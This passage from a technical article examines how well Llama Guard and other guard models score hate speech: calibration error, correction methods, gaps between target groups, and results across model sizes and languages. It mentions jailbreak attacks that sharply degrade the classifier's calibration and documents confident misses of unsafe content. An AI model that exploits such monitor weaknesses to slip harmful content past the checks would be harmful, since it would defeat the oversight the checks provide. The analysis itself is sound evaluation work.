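| Qwen 3 14B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

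Half the texts were hateful, so by these figures Gemma flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones and Qwen about 30 percent. Most of the difference in recall probably comes from where 0.5 falls among each model's scores, so comparing recall alone would make Gemma seem far better at recognising this kind of hate. A higher threshold for Gemma would narrow the difference.

Llama Guard may be less sensitive to wording, because Meta trained it on one prompt layout and a narrow task. But its users change the prompt when they choose among Meta's three descriptions of S10 or write their own. Any such change could shift the scores of posts unrelated to the change. An operator who rewrites S10 should therefore rescore the labelled posts and choose the threshold again.

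## Whether the score can be read as a probability

The formula that sets a threshold based on how harmful false positives and false negatives are works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that 90 percent of messages with a score of 0.90, for example, are unsafe. Researchers have tested the calibration of Llama Guard's overall safe-or-unsafe verdict and found that its scores are often too close to 0 or 1. No one seems to have tested calibration for the hate category alone.

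### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Confidence here means the probability the model gives to its own verdict, so a post with an unsafe score of 0.20 has the verdict "safe" with a confidence of 0.80. The tester sorts messages into bins by confidence and calculates the accuracy in each bin, which is the share of verdicts that are right. The ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of each bin:

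ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of messages in bin b, and N is the total. An invented test of 100 messages with two bins could look like this:

| Confidence | Messages | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11, or 11 percent. The model is overconfident in both bins.

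Because ECE uses confidence in the verdict, it can miss errors in the unsafe score. Suppose 100 posts have a score of 0.90 and 80 of them are hateful, while another 100 have a score of 0.10 and none are. The model has a confidence of 0.90 in all 200 verdicts and is right about 180 of them, or 90 percent. Its ECE is 0, yet the scores in both groups are 0.10 too high. Plotting how often posts with a given unsafe score are hateful would reveal the error.

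A high ECE is therefore good evidence that the scores are wrong, but a low ECE doesn't show that they are right or that the model is useful. If 1 percent of posts are hateful, a model that gives every post a score of 0.01 has an ECE of 0 but identifies none of the hateful ones.

### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues published the main study of guard model calibration in October 2024 and revised it in February 2025. They tested nine models on seven datasets of user prompts, four of chatbot responses, and one of jailbreak attacks, which are inputs written to defeat a chatbot's safety training. They used 15 equal bins between 0 and 1. These are the average ECEs on the first eleven datasets, in percent:

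| Model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 16.1 | 24.0 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.8 |
| HarmBench, Llama version | – | 28.0 |
| HarmBench, Mistral version | – | 17.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 |

(The last three models only classify responses.)

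Liu and colleagues describe an ECE above 10 percent as poor, and every average in the table is above that. The calibration of Meta's models improved with each version on prompts, but not on responses. ECE also varied widely between datasets. For Llama Guard 3 on prompts, it ranged from 7.6 percent on SimpleSafetyTests to 33.4 percent on Aegis.

The main problem is overconfidence. On the prompts in WildGuardMix, one of the larger datasets, Llama Guard 3 made most of its predictions with more than 90 percent confidence, but it missed 35 percent of the unsafe prompts. It wrongly flagged only 4 percent of the safe ones, so most of its confident mistakes were probably harmful prompts that it labeled safe. The same imbalance appears on nearly every dataset that contains both safe and unsafe messages.

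On SimpleSafetyTests, however, most of Llama Guard 3's 7.6 percent ECE must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. The model missed only one of the 100 prompts, all of which are unsafe, and overconfidence about a single mistake can add at most 1 percentage point to the ECE.

Jailbreak attacks sharply raised Llama Guard 3's ECE on prompts, to 46.2 percent. Its ECE on the chatbots' responses to those attacks was 20.8 percent overall. It was 0 for GPT-4 and Claude 2 because their clear refusals were easy to classify. For the other chatbots, it ranged from 17.1 percent for Qwen to 36.5 percent for Koala, an older chatbot, but each of these samples had only about 60 responses.

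Several of the datasets contain hateful messages, but Liu and colleagues did not measure hate separately. They pooled it with all other harms and tested only the safe-or-unsafe verdict, because different models and datasets use different categories. The figure for S10 could therefore be much better or much worse than the 16.1 percent average across all hazards, and a prompt that lists only S10 could also change the scores.

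### Dividing the margin

Temperature scaling divides every logit margin by the same positive number, T. Values of T above 1 pull all scores towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. The tester tries different values of T on labelled messages and keeps the one that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall.

T works like the temperature setting in text generation. It does not change decisions made at a threshold of 0.5 or the ranking of messages, so AUPRC also stays the same. Any other threshold has to be converted to keep the same decisions. With T = 2, a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

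Temperature scaling did little for Llama Guard 3 in Liu and colleagues' main test. The average expected calibration error stayed at 16.1 percent for prompts and fell from 24.0 to 22.0 percent for responses. They chose the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, many of which look dangerous but are harmless, and used the same temperature on every other dataset.

T worked better when it came from similar data. Fitting T on 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix's training set lowered the ECE on that dataset's prompts from 20.5 to 16.4 percent, while the T from XSTest lowered it only to 20.4 percent. On responses, the T from WildGuardMix lowered the ECE from 11.1 to 8.6 percent, while the T from XSTest raised it to 13.0 percent. Someone who wants calibrated hate scores would therefore do better to fit T on a hundred labelled posts of their own than to reuse a value from another study.

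### Shifting the margin

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The tester gives the model a message with no content, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as a bias to remove. The tester then divides each word's probability for a real message by its probability for the blank one.

Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" a probability of 90.5 percent for a blank prompt, which leaves 9.5 percent for "unsafe". After the correction, "unsafe" wins when:

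p / 0.095 > (1 − p) / 0.905

p > 0.095

Here p is the raw unsafe score. Contextual calibration followed by a threshold of 0.5 is therefore the same as a threshold of 0.095 on the raw score. Rescaling the two results to add up to 1 raises every margin by ln(0.905 / 0.095), or about 2.25. When both the prompt and the response were blank, "safe" had a probability of 98.8 percent, so the equivalent threshold for responses is 0.012 and the margin rises by about 4.41.

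Three invented scores show how differently the two methods behave:

| Original score | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Contextual calibration, prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.999 |

Contextual calibration changes the first message's label from "safe" to "unsafe" and makes the model even more confident about the third. Like temperature scaling, it does not change the ranking of the messages.

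On average, it slightly lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE for prompts, from 16.1 to 15.4 percent, but raised it for responses, from 24.0 to 30.6 percent. The breakdown shows where each change came from:

| Dataset | Share unsafe | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Aegis | 65% | 33.4 | 26.3 |
| XSTest | 44% | 13.9 | 8.0 |
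| WildGuardMix | 44% | 20.5 | 15.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 31% | 13.9 | 28.3 |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 14.5 | 21.7 |
| **Responses** | | | |
| BeaverTails | 55% | 32.3 | 21.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 50% | 25.3 | 30.6 |
| HarmBench | 45% | 27.2 | 39.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 17% | 11.1 | 30.3 |

The equivalent thresholds help explain this pattern, though this explanation is an inference and does not come from the paper. A threshold of 0.095 catches more unsafe prompts but also raises more false alarms. That helps on datasets with many unsafe prompts, which Llama Guard 3 tended to miss, and hurts on OpenAI's data and ToxicChat, where most prompts are safe. With a threshold of 0.012, even a response with a very low score counts as unsafe. This helped on BeaverTails, where the model had missed 46 percent of the unsafe responses, but hurt most on WildGuardMix, where five in six responses are safe. On HarmBench,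 Llama Guard 3 already flagged 35 percent of the safe responses and missed only 4 percent of the unsafe ones, so a lower threshold could hardly help.

Liu and colleagues explain the poor result on responses differently. They say the bias is harder to estimate when the input contains several sentences from both the user and the chatbot. Another of their experiments supports this. When they paired a blank response with real prompts, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9 percent after safe prompts but 16.4 percent after unsafe ones. No single shift can correct the preference for "safe" if it depends that much on the user's message.

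The improvement on prompts is also fragile because it depends on two datasets that contain no safe prompts, so false alarms on them are impossible. Without these two, the average ECE would have risen from 19.2 to 19.9 percent. ToxicChat is the closer comparison because hateful posts are rare on most platforms, and the ECE on ToxicChat rose by half.

A blank message is harmless, so a guard model should give "safe" a high probability. The method's premise that an unbiased model would give "safe" and "unsafe" equal probability for a blank message is therefore doubtful for guard models.

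Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which estimates the shift from the average score of a batch of unlabelled messages. A message with the average score gets 0.5, whatever the batch contains. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6 to 24.9 percent.

### Later measurements of Llama Guard

More recent studies agree that the scores are imperfect but disagree about how bad they are. *Safety Reconstructed*, from September 2026, reports an average ECE of 9.5 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B across seven datasets, well below the averages from 2024. Part of the difference comes from the choice of datasets, but on the three prompt datasets that both studies used, the ECE is also only about half as high:

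| Dataset | Liu and colleagues | *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation data | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| ToxicChat | 14.5 | 7.7 |
| XSTest | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| BeaverTails | 32.3 | 26.6 |

It is unclear why, but the two teams may have used different prompts or read the score from different token positions. A published ECE applies to a model in a particular setup, so operators can't assume it holds for their own setup.

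The studies do agree that BeaverTails is difficult. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured an ECE of 25.6 percent on it for Llama Guard 3 8B and 28.7 percent for the 1B model. The 8B model classified about 72 percent of the responses correctly, so if it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 98 percent. Temperature scaling reduced the two ECEs to 17.4 and 18.1 percent. The best temperature for both models was 5.0, which appears to be the highest value allowed, so a higher one might have helped more.

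Llama Guard 4 is not better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average ECE of 12.7 percent for it, along with its negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This measure uses the unsafe score directly, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.47. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.69, which is worse than the 0.69 that would result from giving every message an uninformative score of 0.5. A few extreme errors could be responsible, because one unsafe message with a score of 0.00001 adds as much as about 17 messages with a score of 0.5.

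Llama Guard's scores are even less reliable as probabilities on unfamiliar inputs. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on records of AI agents using software tools and on conversations judged under custom policies. Its ECE was between 32 and 41 percent on the three datasets. Meta did not design the model for such inputs, but the scores gave little sign that its judgments were unreliable. Social media posts are much closer to its training data than agent records are, though they are not chatbot conversations either.

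### Training for better scores

Temperature scaling and contextual calibration adjust a finished model. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 instead change how the model learns.

Pinneri and Louizos started from the observation that rewording a message can change its score drastically. In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got a 0.98 probability of being safe, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got only 0.41. Llama Guard 3 8B gave an unsafe score of 0.74 to a demand to shut mentally disabled people away from society, but only 0.13 to a paraphrase that recommended this for their own protection and society's benefit. The paraphrase arguably softens the meaning a little, but it still calls for excluding the same people.

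To fix this, they generate several paraphrases of each response and train the model to give them all the same score. The target score is deliberately cautious, so it stays close to the less safe majority when a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest. The training uses no human labels. After training, the two statements about disabled people scored 0.91 and 0.75.

The training did not aim at calibration, but it reduced the 8B model's ECE on BeaverTails from 25.6 to 18.2 percent, about as much as temperature scaling did. The two methods together reduced it to 11.8 percent, and the 1B model's ECE to 12.0 percent. Accuracy also rose by two to three percentage points, which temperature scaling alone could not have done. These results are the most useful ones for anyone who wants to keep using Llama Guard 3, but an ECE of 12 percent is still large for anyone who needs literal probabilities.

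Pham and colleagues aim at calibration directly. They rewrite each training case in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and an agent's activity log. For each version, they compare the model's confidence c with r, the average probability it gives to the correct label on the other versions with the same label, and add a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ_over × max(0, c − r − δ₊)² + λ_under × max(0, r − c − δ₋)²

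The two δ values are tolerances, so small gaps add no penalty. The weight λ_over is larger than λ_under because a confident mistake can let harmful content through, while an underconfident verdict can go to a human reviewer. For example, with a tolerance of 0.05, a model that is 0.95 confident about one version but averages 0.60 on the others has an excess of 0.30, which the formula squares and multiplies by λ_over.

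The resulting model, built from the smallest Qwen3Guard, had an average ECE of 7.9 percent on the three unfamiliar datasets. The average was about 30 percent without the penalty, 18.5 percent with temperature scaling instead of the penalty, and 15.3 percent with contextual calibration instead. The training barely changed calibration on ordinary prompts and responses, so it seems to help with new formats.

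LLaDA-Guard, the new model in *Safety Reconstructed*, replaces the one-word verdict. It hides some of the words in a message and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the message is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The margin is the difference between the two results. A score built from many words should depend less on a single alarming phrase. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE was 8.75 percent, the lowest of the 13 models compared, but only slightly below Llama Guard 3's 9.5 percent. That lead comes entirely from BeaverTails. On the other six datasets, Llama Guard 3 averaged 6.7 percent and LLaDA-Guard 7.9 percent.

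A more radical change is to train on probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProbGuard* to predict whether a partly written response would turn out to be unsafe. They had a chatbot finish each response 16 times, used another model to judge the results, and trained their guard on the share that were unsafe, so four unsafe endings out of 16 gave a target of 0.25. Their version of ECE also bins messages by predicted risk, so it avoids the usual version's blind spot. For responses from one Qwen model, the guard's ECE was 2.5 percent, compared with 9.8 percent for the best alternative.

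Llama Guard 3 did far worse in the same tests, but it was trained to judge text that already exists, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it performs in ordinary use. The same approach could work for hate speech if the training data kept all the annotators' votes.

### Guard models that reason first

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes their scores much less informative. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8 percent of one such model's scores were at 0 or 1. This is probably because the reasoning has already determined the verdict, which leaves little uncertainty about the next word. Na's own guard, which gives a probability without reasoning first, had an ECE of 4.3 percent, or 1.5 percent after temperature scaling.

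Rescaling cannot repair scores that are stuck in this way, because two messages with identical scores will still have identical scores afterwards. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) shows the practical effect by setting each model's threshold so that 1 percent of harmless messages were flagged. At those thresholds, a small classifier that answers directly caught 44.8 percent of the harmful messages, and a reasoning model caught 10.1 percent. Llama Guard also gives its verdict without reasoning, so its scores are better in this respect than those of some of its more elaborate successors.

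### Calibrating a hate score

None of these studies measured how well Llama Guard's score for S10 is calibrated. The closest work on hate is *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024), which tested general language models on implicit hate speech, hate expressed without openly hateful words. It estimated the models' confidence by asking them for a percentage, by repeating the question and counting how often the answers agreed, and by reading the logits. It reports limitations in the models' calibration, but it tested older chat models on a different task, so its results don't provide a calibration figure for Llama Guard.

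An operator who needs real probabilities therefore has to calibrate the score on labelled posts from their own platform, using the same single-category prompt as in production. Platt scaling, a standard method, uses those posts to fit two numbers, a and b, and replaces each margin m with a × m + b. Multiplying by a rescales the margin, as temperature scaling does, and adding b shifts it, much like contextual calibration. If hateful posts are more common in the sample than on the platform, the operator must also correct b for the difference.

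The operator should then check the result on posts that were not used for fitting, by dividing them into ranges of unsafe score and counting how many in each range are hateful. This takes a fair number of labels, because with 50 posts in a range and a true rate of 90 percent, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 4 percentage points. The check can also miss differences between target groups, since scores that are too high for posts about Muslims and too low for posts about women could cancel out. Jin, Wanner and Koya tried correcting hate scores separately for each target group, but it failed.

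## How model size changes results across target groups, hazards and languages

The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 catches more hate speech than the 1B version and raises fewer false alarms. The improvement is large for hate against disabled people and trans people, small for hate against women, and absent for hate against immigrants. Most of the evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who ran both models on the same posts with category S10, the first-token score and a threshold of 0.5. Meta has compared the two sizes by language, but only for all hazards together. Comparisons by individual hazard are hard to find.

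### HateCheck and GPT-HateCheck

HateCheck has 29 kinds of test post, based on interviews about online hate with people at nongovernmental organisations. Eighteen kinds are hateful, including threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question and hate with deliberate misspellings. The other eleven are harmless, such as "No [group] deserves to die". Many posts come from templates filled in with each of the seven target groups. Five annotators checked every post.

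The templates allow clean comparisons between groups, but they produce short, stilted posts. In 2024, Jin and Wanner therefore helped create GPT-HateCheck. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new posts for it, covering 24 of the 29 kinds and leaving out the misspellings. Each group has between 606 and 741 posts. The posts are more varied and read more like real ones, and their content differs by group. Hateful posts about gay people often use words like "abomination", while those about immigrants often call them a drain on the economy.

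In *Disentangling Biases in LLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Jin reports that crowdworkers judged only about 1,000 of the messages in GPT-HateCheck. They often disagreed, so experts rechecked whether the messages matched the intended kind. GPT-3.5 struggled to write some kinds of message. When it had to use a harmless word that resembles a slur against trans people, it once wrote "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!"

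### Recall and precision by target group

These are the two models' results on GPT-HateCheck:

| Target group | Recall, 1B | Recall, 8B | Precision, 1B | Precision, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trans people | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gay people | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Black people | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Disabled people | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
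| Muslims | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Immigrants | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Average recall rose from 0.86 for the 1B model to 0.92 for the 8B model, but the gap between the best and worst target groups hardly changed. It was 0.21 for the 1B model, between gay people and disabled people, and 0.20 for the 8B model, where recall was lowest for immigrants and highest for gay people and Muslims.

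Although the gaps are similar, the 8B model has low recall for fewer groups. The 1B model's recall was between 0.76 and 0.83 for hateful posts about trans people, disabled people, women and immigrants. The 8B model raised recall to at least 0.93 for trans people and disabled people, but it still misses about one in six hateful posts about women and one in five about immigrants.

About two thirds of the posts are hateful, or roughly 400 to 500 per group, so a recall near 0.80 has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The fall from 0.81 to 0.79 for immigrants may therefore be due to chance, and the 4-point rise for women is also uncertain. The gains of 12 points for trans people and 17 for disabled people are too large to be due to chance.

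On this test, even the 1B model did better on average than the older detectors that Jin and colleagues tried. Its average F1 was 0.90, and the 8B model's was 0.95. Google's Perspective API, set to its "identity attack" score, averaged 0.84. HateBERT, a much smaller model with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities, averaged 0.79. ToxDect-roberta, which was designed to reduce bias, averaged 0.61 and caught only a quarter of the hateful posts about women.

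*PersonaHate* (2026) also reports uneven results on a dataset other than GPT-HateCheck, with an 11-point gap in F1 between Llama Guard 3's best and worst identity categories.

With the 8B model, precision rose to 0.99 or 1.00 for every target group except Black people, for whom it stayed at 0.88. If two thirds of the posts about Black people are hateful, as in the dataset overall, each model wrongly flagged between 60 and 70 harmless posts about them. The 8B model made about 75 false alarms in total, so most were on posts about this group. Across the other six groups, false alarms fell from roughly 90 to about 10.

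Reclaimed slurs are a likely reason, because both test sets include them and a larger model may not handle them better. Jin and colleagues do not break down the errors in a way that would confirm this.

### Changing only the group's name

Lower recall for women could mean that the word "women" itself lowers the score, or that hateful posts about women differ in content from those about other groups. To tell which, Jin and colleagues tested sentences that differ only in the group they name. They took the HateCheck templates that have exactly one version for each of the seven groups and removed those with slurs for particular groups, because some slurs are worse than others. This left 333 templates and 2,331 sentences.

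An unbiased model would give "I hate immigrants" and "I hate trans people" the same score. For each template, Jin and colleagues subtracted the median of the seven scores from each score. They then averaged the differences for each group g:

bias_g = (1 / 333) × Σ_t (score_t,g − median_t)

Here t is a template, score_t,g is its score with group g filled in, and median_t is the median of its seven scores. Suppose a template scores 0.98 for six groups and 0.03 for women. The difference from the median is −0.95 for women and 0 for the other groups. If 14 of the 333 templates had these scores and each of the rest scored all seven groups equally, the bias for women would be 14 × (−0.95) / 333, or about −0.04.

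All the detectors were biased in the same direction for five of the groups. Naming gay people, Black people or Muslims raised the score, and naming women or disabled people lowered it. The largest bias was 33.9 points, in ToxDect-roberta's scores for Black people. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 was less biased than the 1B version.

This can be true even though the gap in recall between groups stayed almost as large, because the two tests measure different things. The template test changes only the group's name, while the posts in GPT-HateCheck also differ in what they accuse each group of. Even if the name had no effect on a model's score, the model could still miss more hate against immigrants, because complaints about jobs and public money look more like ordinary politics than a call to eradicate someone does.

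The template sentences, such as "[Group] are disgusting", are also so blunt that a better model may score nearly all of them correctly, whichever group they name. Its measured bias would then fall towards zero, but this would not reveal how it handles subtler posts. The gap in recall depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest recall, so progress for trans people and disabled people could not reduce it while recall for immigrants stayed at 0.79.

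Averaging can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. If naming women lowered the score in ten templates and raised it by the same amount in ten others, the measured bias would be zero, although 20 verdicts might have changed.

### Women and immigrants in newer models

A later study used a stricter version of the template test and found a similar weakness in much newer models. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave 421 HateCheck templates to four general language models, including DeepSeek Flash and Tencent's Hy4 Preview. They counted wrong verdicts instead of averaging scores. For each group, they subtracted the average error on the other six groups from the group's own error:

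excess error_g = average over templates of (e_t,g − average of e_t,h over the other six groups h)

Here e is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one.

All four models were at least 95 percent accurate on HateCheck overall, with hateful and harmless posts weighted equally. Yet Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful sentences about women. Hy4 also missed hateful sentences about immigrants 2.9 points more often.

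The reasons the models had to give for their verdicts suggest a possible cause. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. Hy4 missed hate against women in 30 templates. In 22 of them, its stated reason was that the sentence was personal or didn't target a group, yet it cited protected status for at least one other group. A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its verdict, and Wang and Song present these reasons only as evidence of the models' stated standards.

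The verdicts on "women like you" and "trans people like you" should match. One could argue that the first phrase is aimed at one person, but then so is the second.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic but not immigration status. The gap for women shrank slightly, to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. For immigrants, Hy4's excess error rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It labeled 13 hateful sentences that it had caught before as not hateful, on the grounds that the definition did not mention immigrants.

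The larger Llama Guard may have done no better on immigrants because S10 does not list immigration status either. If the 8B model follows the written definition more closely than the 1B does, its narrower reading of the rule could offset any gain from better understanding. This explanation holds only if the prompt contained the full definition, and Jin and colleagues do not specify which wording they used. Adding "immigration status" to S10 and running both models again would test it directly.

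The comparison is limited because none of these four models is a guard model and Wang and Song did not compare sizes within a family. Wang and Song do show that newer general models can still have a gap for women, which makes it less likely that choosing a bigger guard model will remove that gap.

### Subtracting each group's bias

Jin and colleagues measured each group's bias on HateCheck, then tried to remove it on GPT-HateCheck by subtracting it from every score for that group. In their example, a post about Muslims scores 0.65 and the bias is 0.13, so the corrected score is 0.52. Subtracting the bias and then applying a threshold of 0.5 is the same as giving each group its own threshold of 0.5 plus its bias.

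The correction raised the Perspective API's recall from 0.62 to 0.78 for women and from 0.55 to 0.75 for disabled people, while lowering precision by 2 or 3 points. It changed recall for both sizes of Llama Guard 3 by at most 0.01 for any group, or about four or five hateful posts.

Small threshold changes affect few of Llama Guard's verdicts because its scores lie almost entirely near 0 or 1. With a bias of −0.04, the threshold for women falls from 0.50 to 0.46. Only posts that score between those values change verdict, and there are hardly any. A missed post that scores 0.02 is still far below the threshold. The Perspective API's scores are spread more evenly, so a small shift changes many verdicts.

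For scores like these, an average bias can also come from a few large errors. In the invented example above, the bias of −0.04 came from 14 templates in which the score fell sharply, and the other 319 had no bias. Subtracting the average changes every post's score slightly, when a few posts need a large correction and the rest need none.

A separate correction on the logit margin would have more effect, because the margin spreads out scores that are squeezed together near 0. A score of 0.02 corresponds to a margin of about −3.9, so the margin threshold would have to be at least that low to catch that post. This would help only if missed hateful posts have higher margins than harmless posts about the same group. Jin and colleagues did not test this, and they call their own method naive.

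Any correction by group also requires identifying which group a post is about. The test sets include that label, but a real platform would need another classifier to predict it and a further rule for posts that attack two groups at once.

### Emotion and stereotypes

People who condemn hate speech are often angry or sad about it, and a detector that reacts to negative emotion could silence them. To check for this, Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o name the main emotion that each post in GPT-HateCheck expresses towards the target group, choosing from 27 emotions. They then grouped the emotions as positive, negative or ambiguous and calculated the share of correct verdicts:

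| Posts | Number | 1B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful, negative emotion | 523 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Not hateful, ambiguous | 121 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Not hateful, positive emotion | 811 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Hateful, negative emotion | 2,976 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

(Only seven hateful posts had a positive or ambiguous label, too few to be informative.)

Moving from the 1B to the 8B model helps most on harmless posts with a negative emotion, where accuracy matters most for people who speak out against hate. The 1B model wrongly flagged 15 percent of these posts and the 8B model 6 percent, compared with 68 percent for HateBERT. Accuracy also rose for individual emotions, from 0.76 to 0.95 for sadness and from 0.60 to 0.77 for annoyance, although each had only about 50 posts. Accuracy on posts that express fear stayed at 0.82.

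The ambiguous posts are the exception, but the fall from 0.81 to 0.78 is a difference of only about four posts. The "ambiguous" label may also be misleading. GPT-4o found no emotion in 125 posts, and the hateful and harmless ambiguous groups together contain exactly 125. So they seem to be posts with no detected emotion towards the target group, not posts that express surprise or confusion. Some could be the reclaimed slurs, since someone who casually uses a slur about themselves may not be expressing any particular feeling about their group.

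Jin and colleagues also looked at how strong the stereotype in each post is. They used a theory from social psychology that describes stereotypes by warmth and competence. A separate language model judged whether each post agreed with or contradicted statements such as "This message expresses warmth towards women." The warmth score was:

warmth = P(agrees that it expresses warmth) + P(contradicts that it expresses coldness) − P(contradicts that it expresses warmth) − P(agrees that it expresses coldness)

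The score runs from −2 to 2, and competence is scored the same way. Jin and colleagues sorted the posts into ten clusters and found that detectors were more accurate on clusters whose scores were farther from zero, where posts express a strong stereotype or strong praise that counters it. Both sizes of Llama Guard showed a similar trend.

That finding helps explain which posts the models miss, but not the gaps between groups. Hateful posts about women average −1.06 for warmth and −1.32 for competence, a distance of 1.69 from zero. Those about trans people are 1.57 from zero, yet the 8B model caught far more of them. The kind of stereotype may matter more than its strength. Hateful posts about women often portray them as weak, emotional or bad at driving, and a model may classify that as condescension or a joke rather than hate speech.

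### Results by language

Meta compared the two sizes in ten languages on its internal test. The figures cover all hazards together, so they are only indirect evidence about hate. The 1B model has two sets of figures, because those in the model card from September 2024 differ from those that *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* reported two months later. Each cell gives F1, then the false positive rate:

| Language | 8B | 1B, model card | 1B, later paper |
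|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 / 0.040 | 0.899 / 0.090 | 0.899 / 0.090 |
| French | 0.943 / 0.036 | 0.939 / 0.012 | 0.939 / 0.012 |
| German | 0.877 / 0.032 | 0.845 / 0.036 | 0.851 / 0.060 |
| Italian | 0.873 / 0.038 | 0.897 / 0.111 | 0.897 / 0.111 |
| Spanish | 0.875 / 0.023 | 0.837 / 0.083 | 0.840 / 0.084 |
| Portuguese | 0.860 / 0.060 | 0.763 / 0.114 | 0.798 / 0.108 |
| Hindi | 0.871 / 0.050 | 0.680 / 0.057 | 0.815 / 0.088 |
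| Vietnamese | 0.890 / 0.034 | 0.723 / 0.130 | 0.819 / 0.099 |
| Indonesian | 0.915 / 0.048 | 0.875 / 0.083 | 0.875 / 0.083 |
| Thai | 0.834 / 0.030 | 0.749 / 0.078 | – |

The 8B model has a higher F1 than the 1B model in every language except Italian, and a lower false positive rate in every language except French. The model card and the paper give different figures for how far the 1B model's F1 falls behind outside English. In Hindi, the gap is 19 points in the card but only 6 in the paper, and the reason for the difference is unclear. A developer who works in Hindi, Vietnamese or Portuguese should measure the 1B model's accuracy before relying on either set of figures.

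Recall is missing from both tables, but it follows from F1, the false positive rate (FPR) and the share of unsafe messages in the test, π:

recall = F1 × (1 + FPR × (1 − π) / π) / (2 − F1)

About 43 percent of the messages in Meta's English test were unsafe. With that share, the formula gives a recall of 0.93 for the 8B model, which matches the published English figure, and about 0.91 for the 1B model. The 1B model misses only slightly more unsafe messages in English. Its main weakness is false alarms, of which it raises more than twice as many as the 8B model.

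The two exceptions look like differences in strictness. If the Italian test also had 43 percent unsafe messages, the 1B model caught about 93 percent of them and the 8B about 81 percent, but the 1B also flagged almost three times as many harmless ones. In French the 1B was more lenient. It caught about 90 percent of unsafe messages, compared with 93 percent for the 8B, and raised a third as many false alarms. A different threshold for each language might reverse either result. AUPRC would show which model ranks messages better, but neither table includes it.

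The multilingual version of HateCheck should make it possible to compare the two sizes on hate in several languages. Until someone publishes such a test, Meta's figures give reason to expect larger losses from the 1B model in some languages, but they don't measure those losses for hate.

### The compressed 1B model

Meta's compressed 1B model for phones is even smaller but sometimes scores higher. To make it, Meta first removed the 4 layers out of 16 that changed their input least and narrowed the other 12. This reduced the model from 2.8 to 2.1 gigabytes.

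It then stored most weights as 4-bit whole numbers instead of 16-bit decimals. The weights in the model's main layers share a scale s in groups of 256, and each weight w becomes:

Q(w) = s × clip(round(w / s), −8, 7), where s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 7.5

The clip function limits the rounded number to between −8 and 7, the range that 4 bits can hold. If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, the scale is 0.02. Dividing a weight of 0.047 by this scale gives 2.35, which rounds to 2, and multiplying by the scale again gives 0.04. Meta kept training the model with this rounding so that it could adapt to the errors. Further reductions in size, including the shortened list of output words, brought the model to about 0.4 gigabytes.

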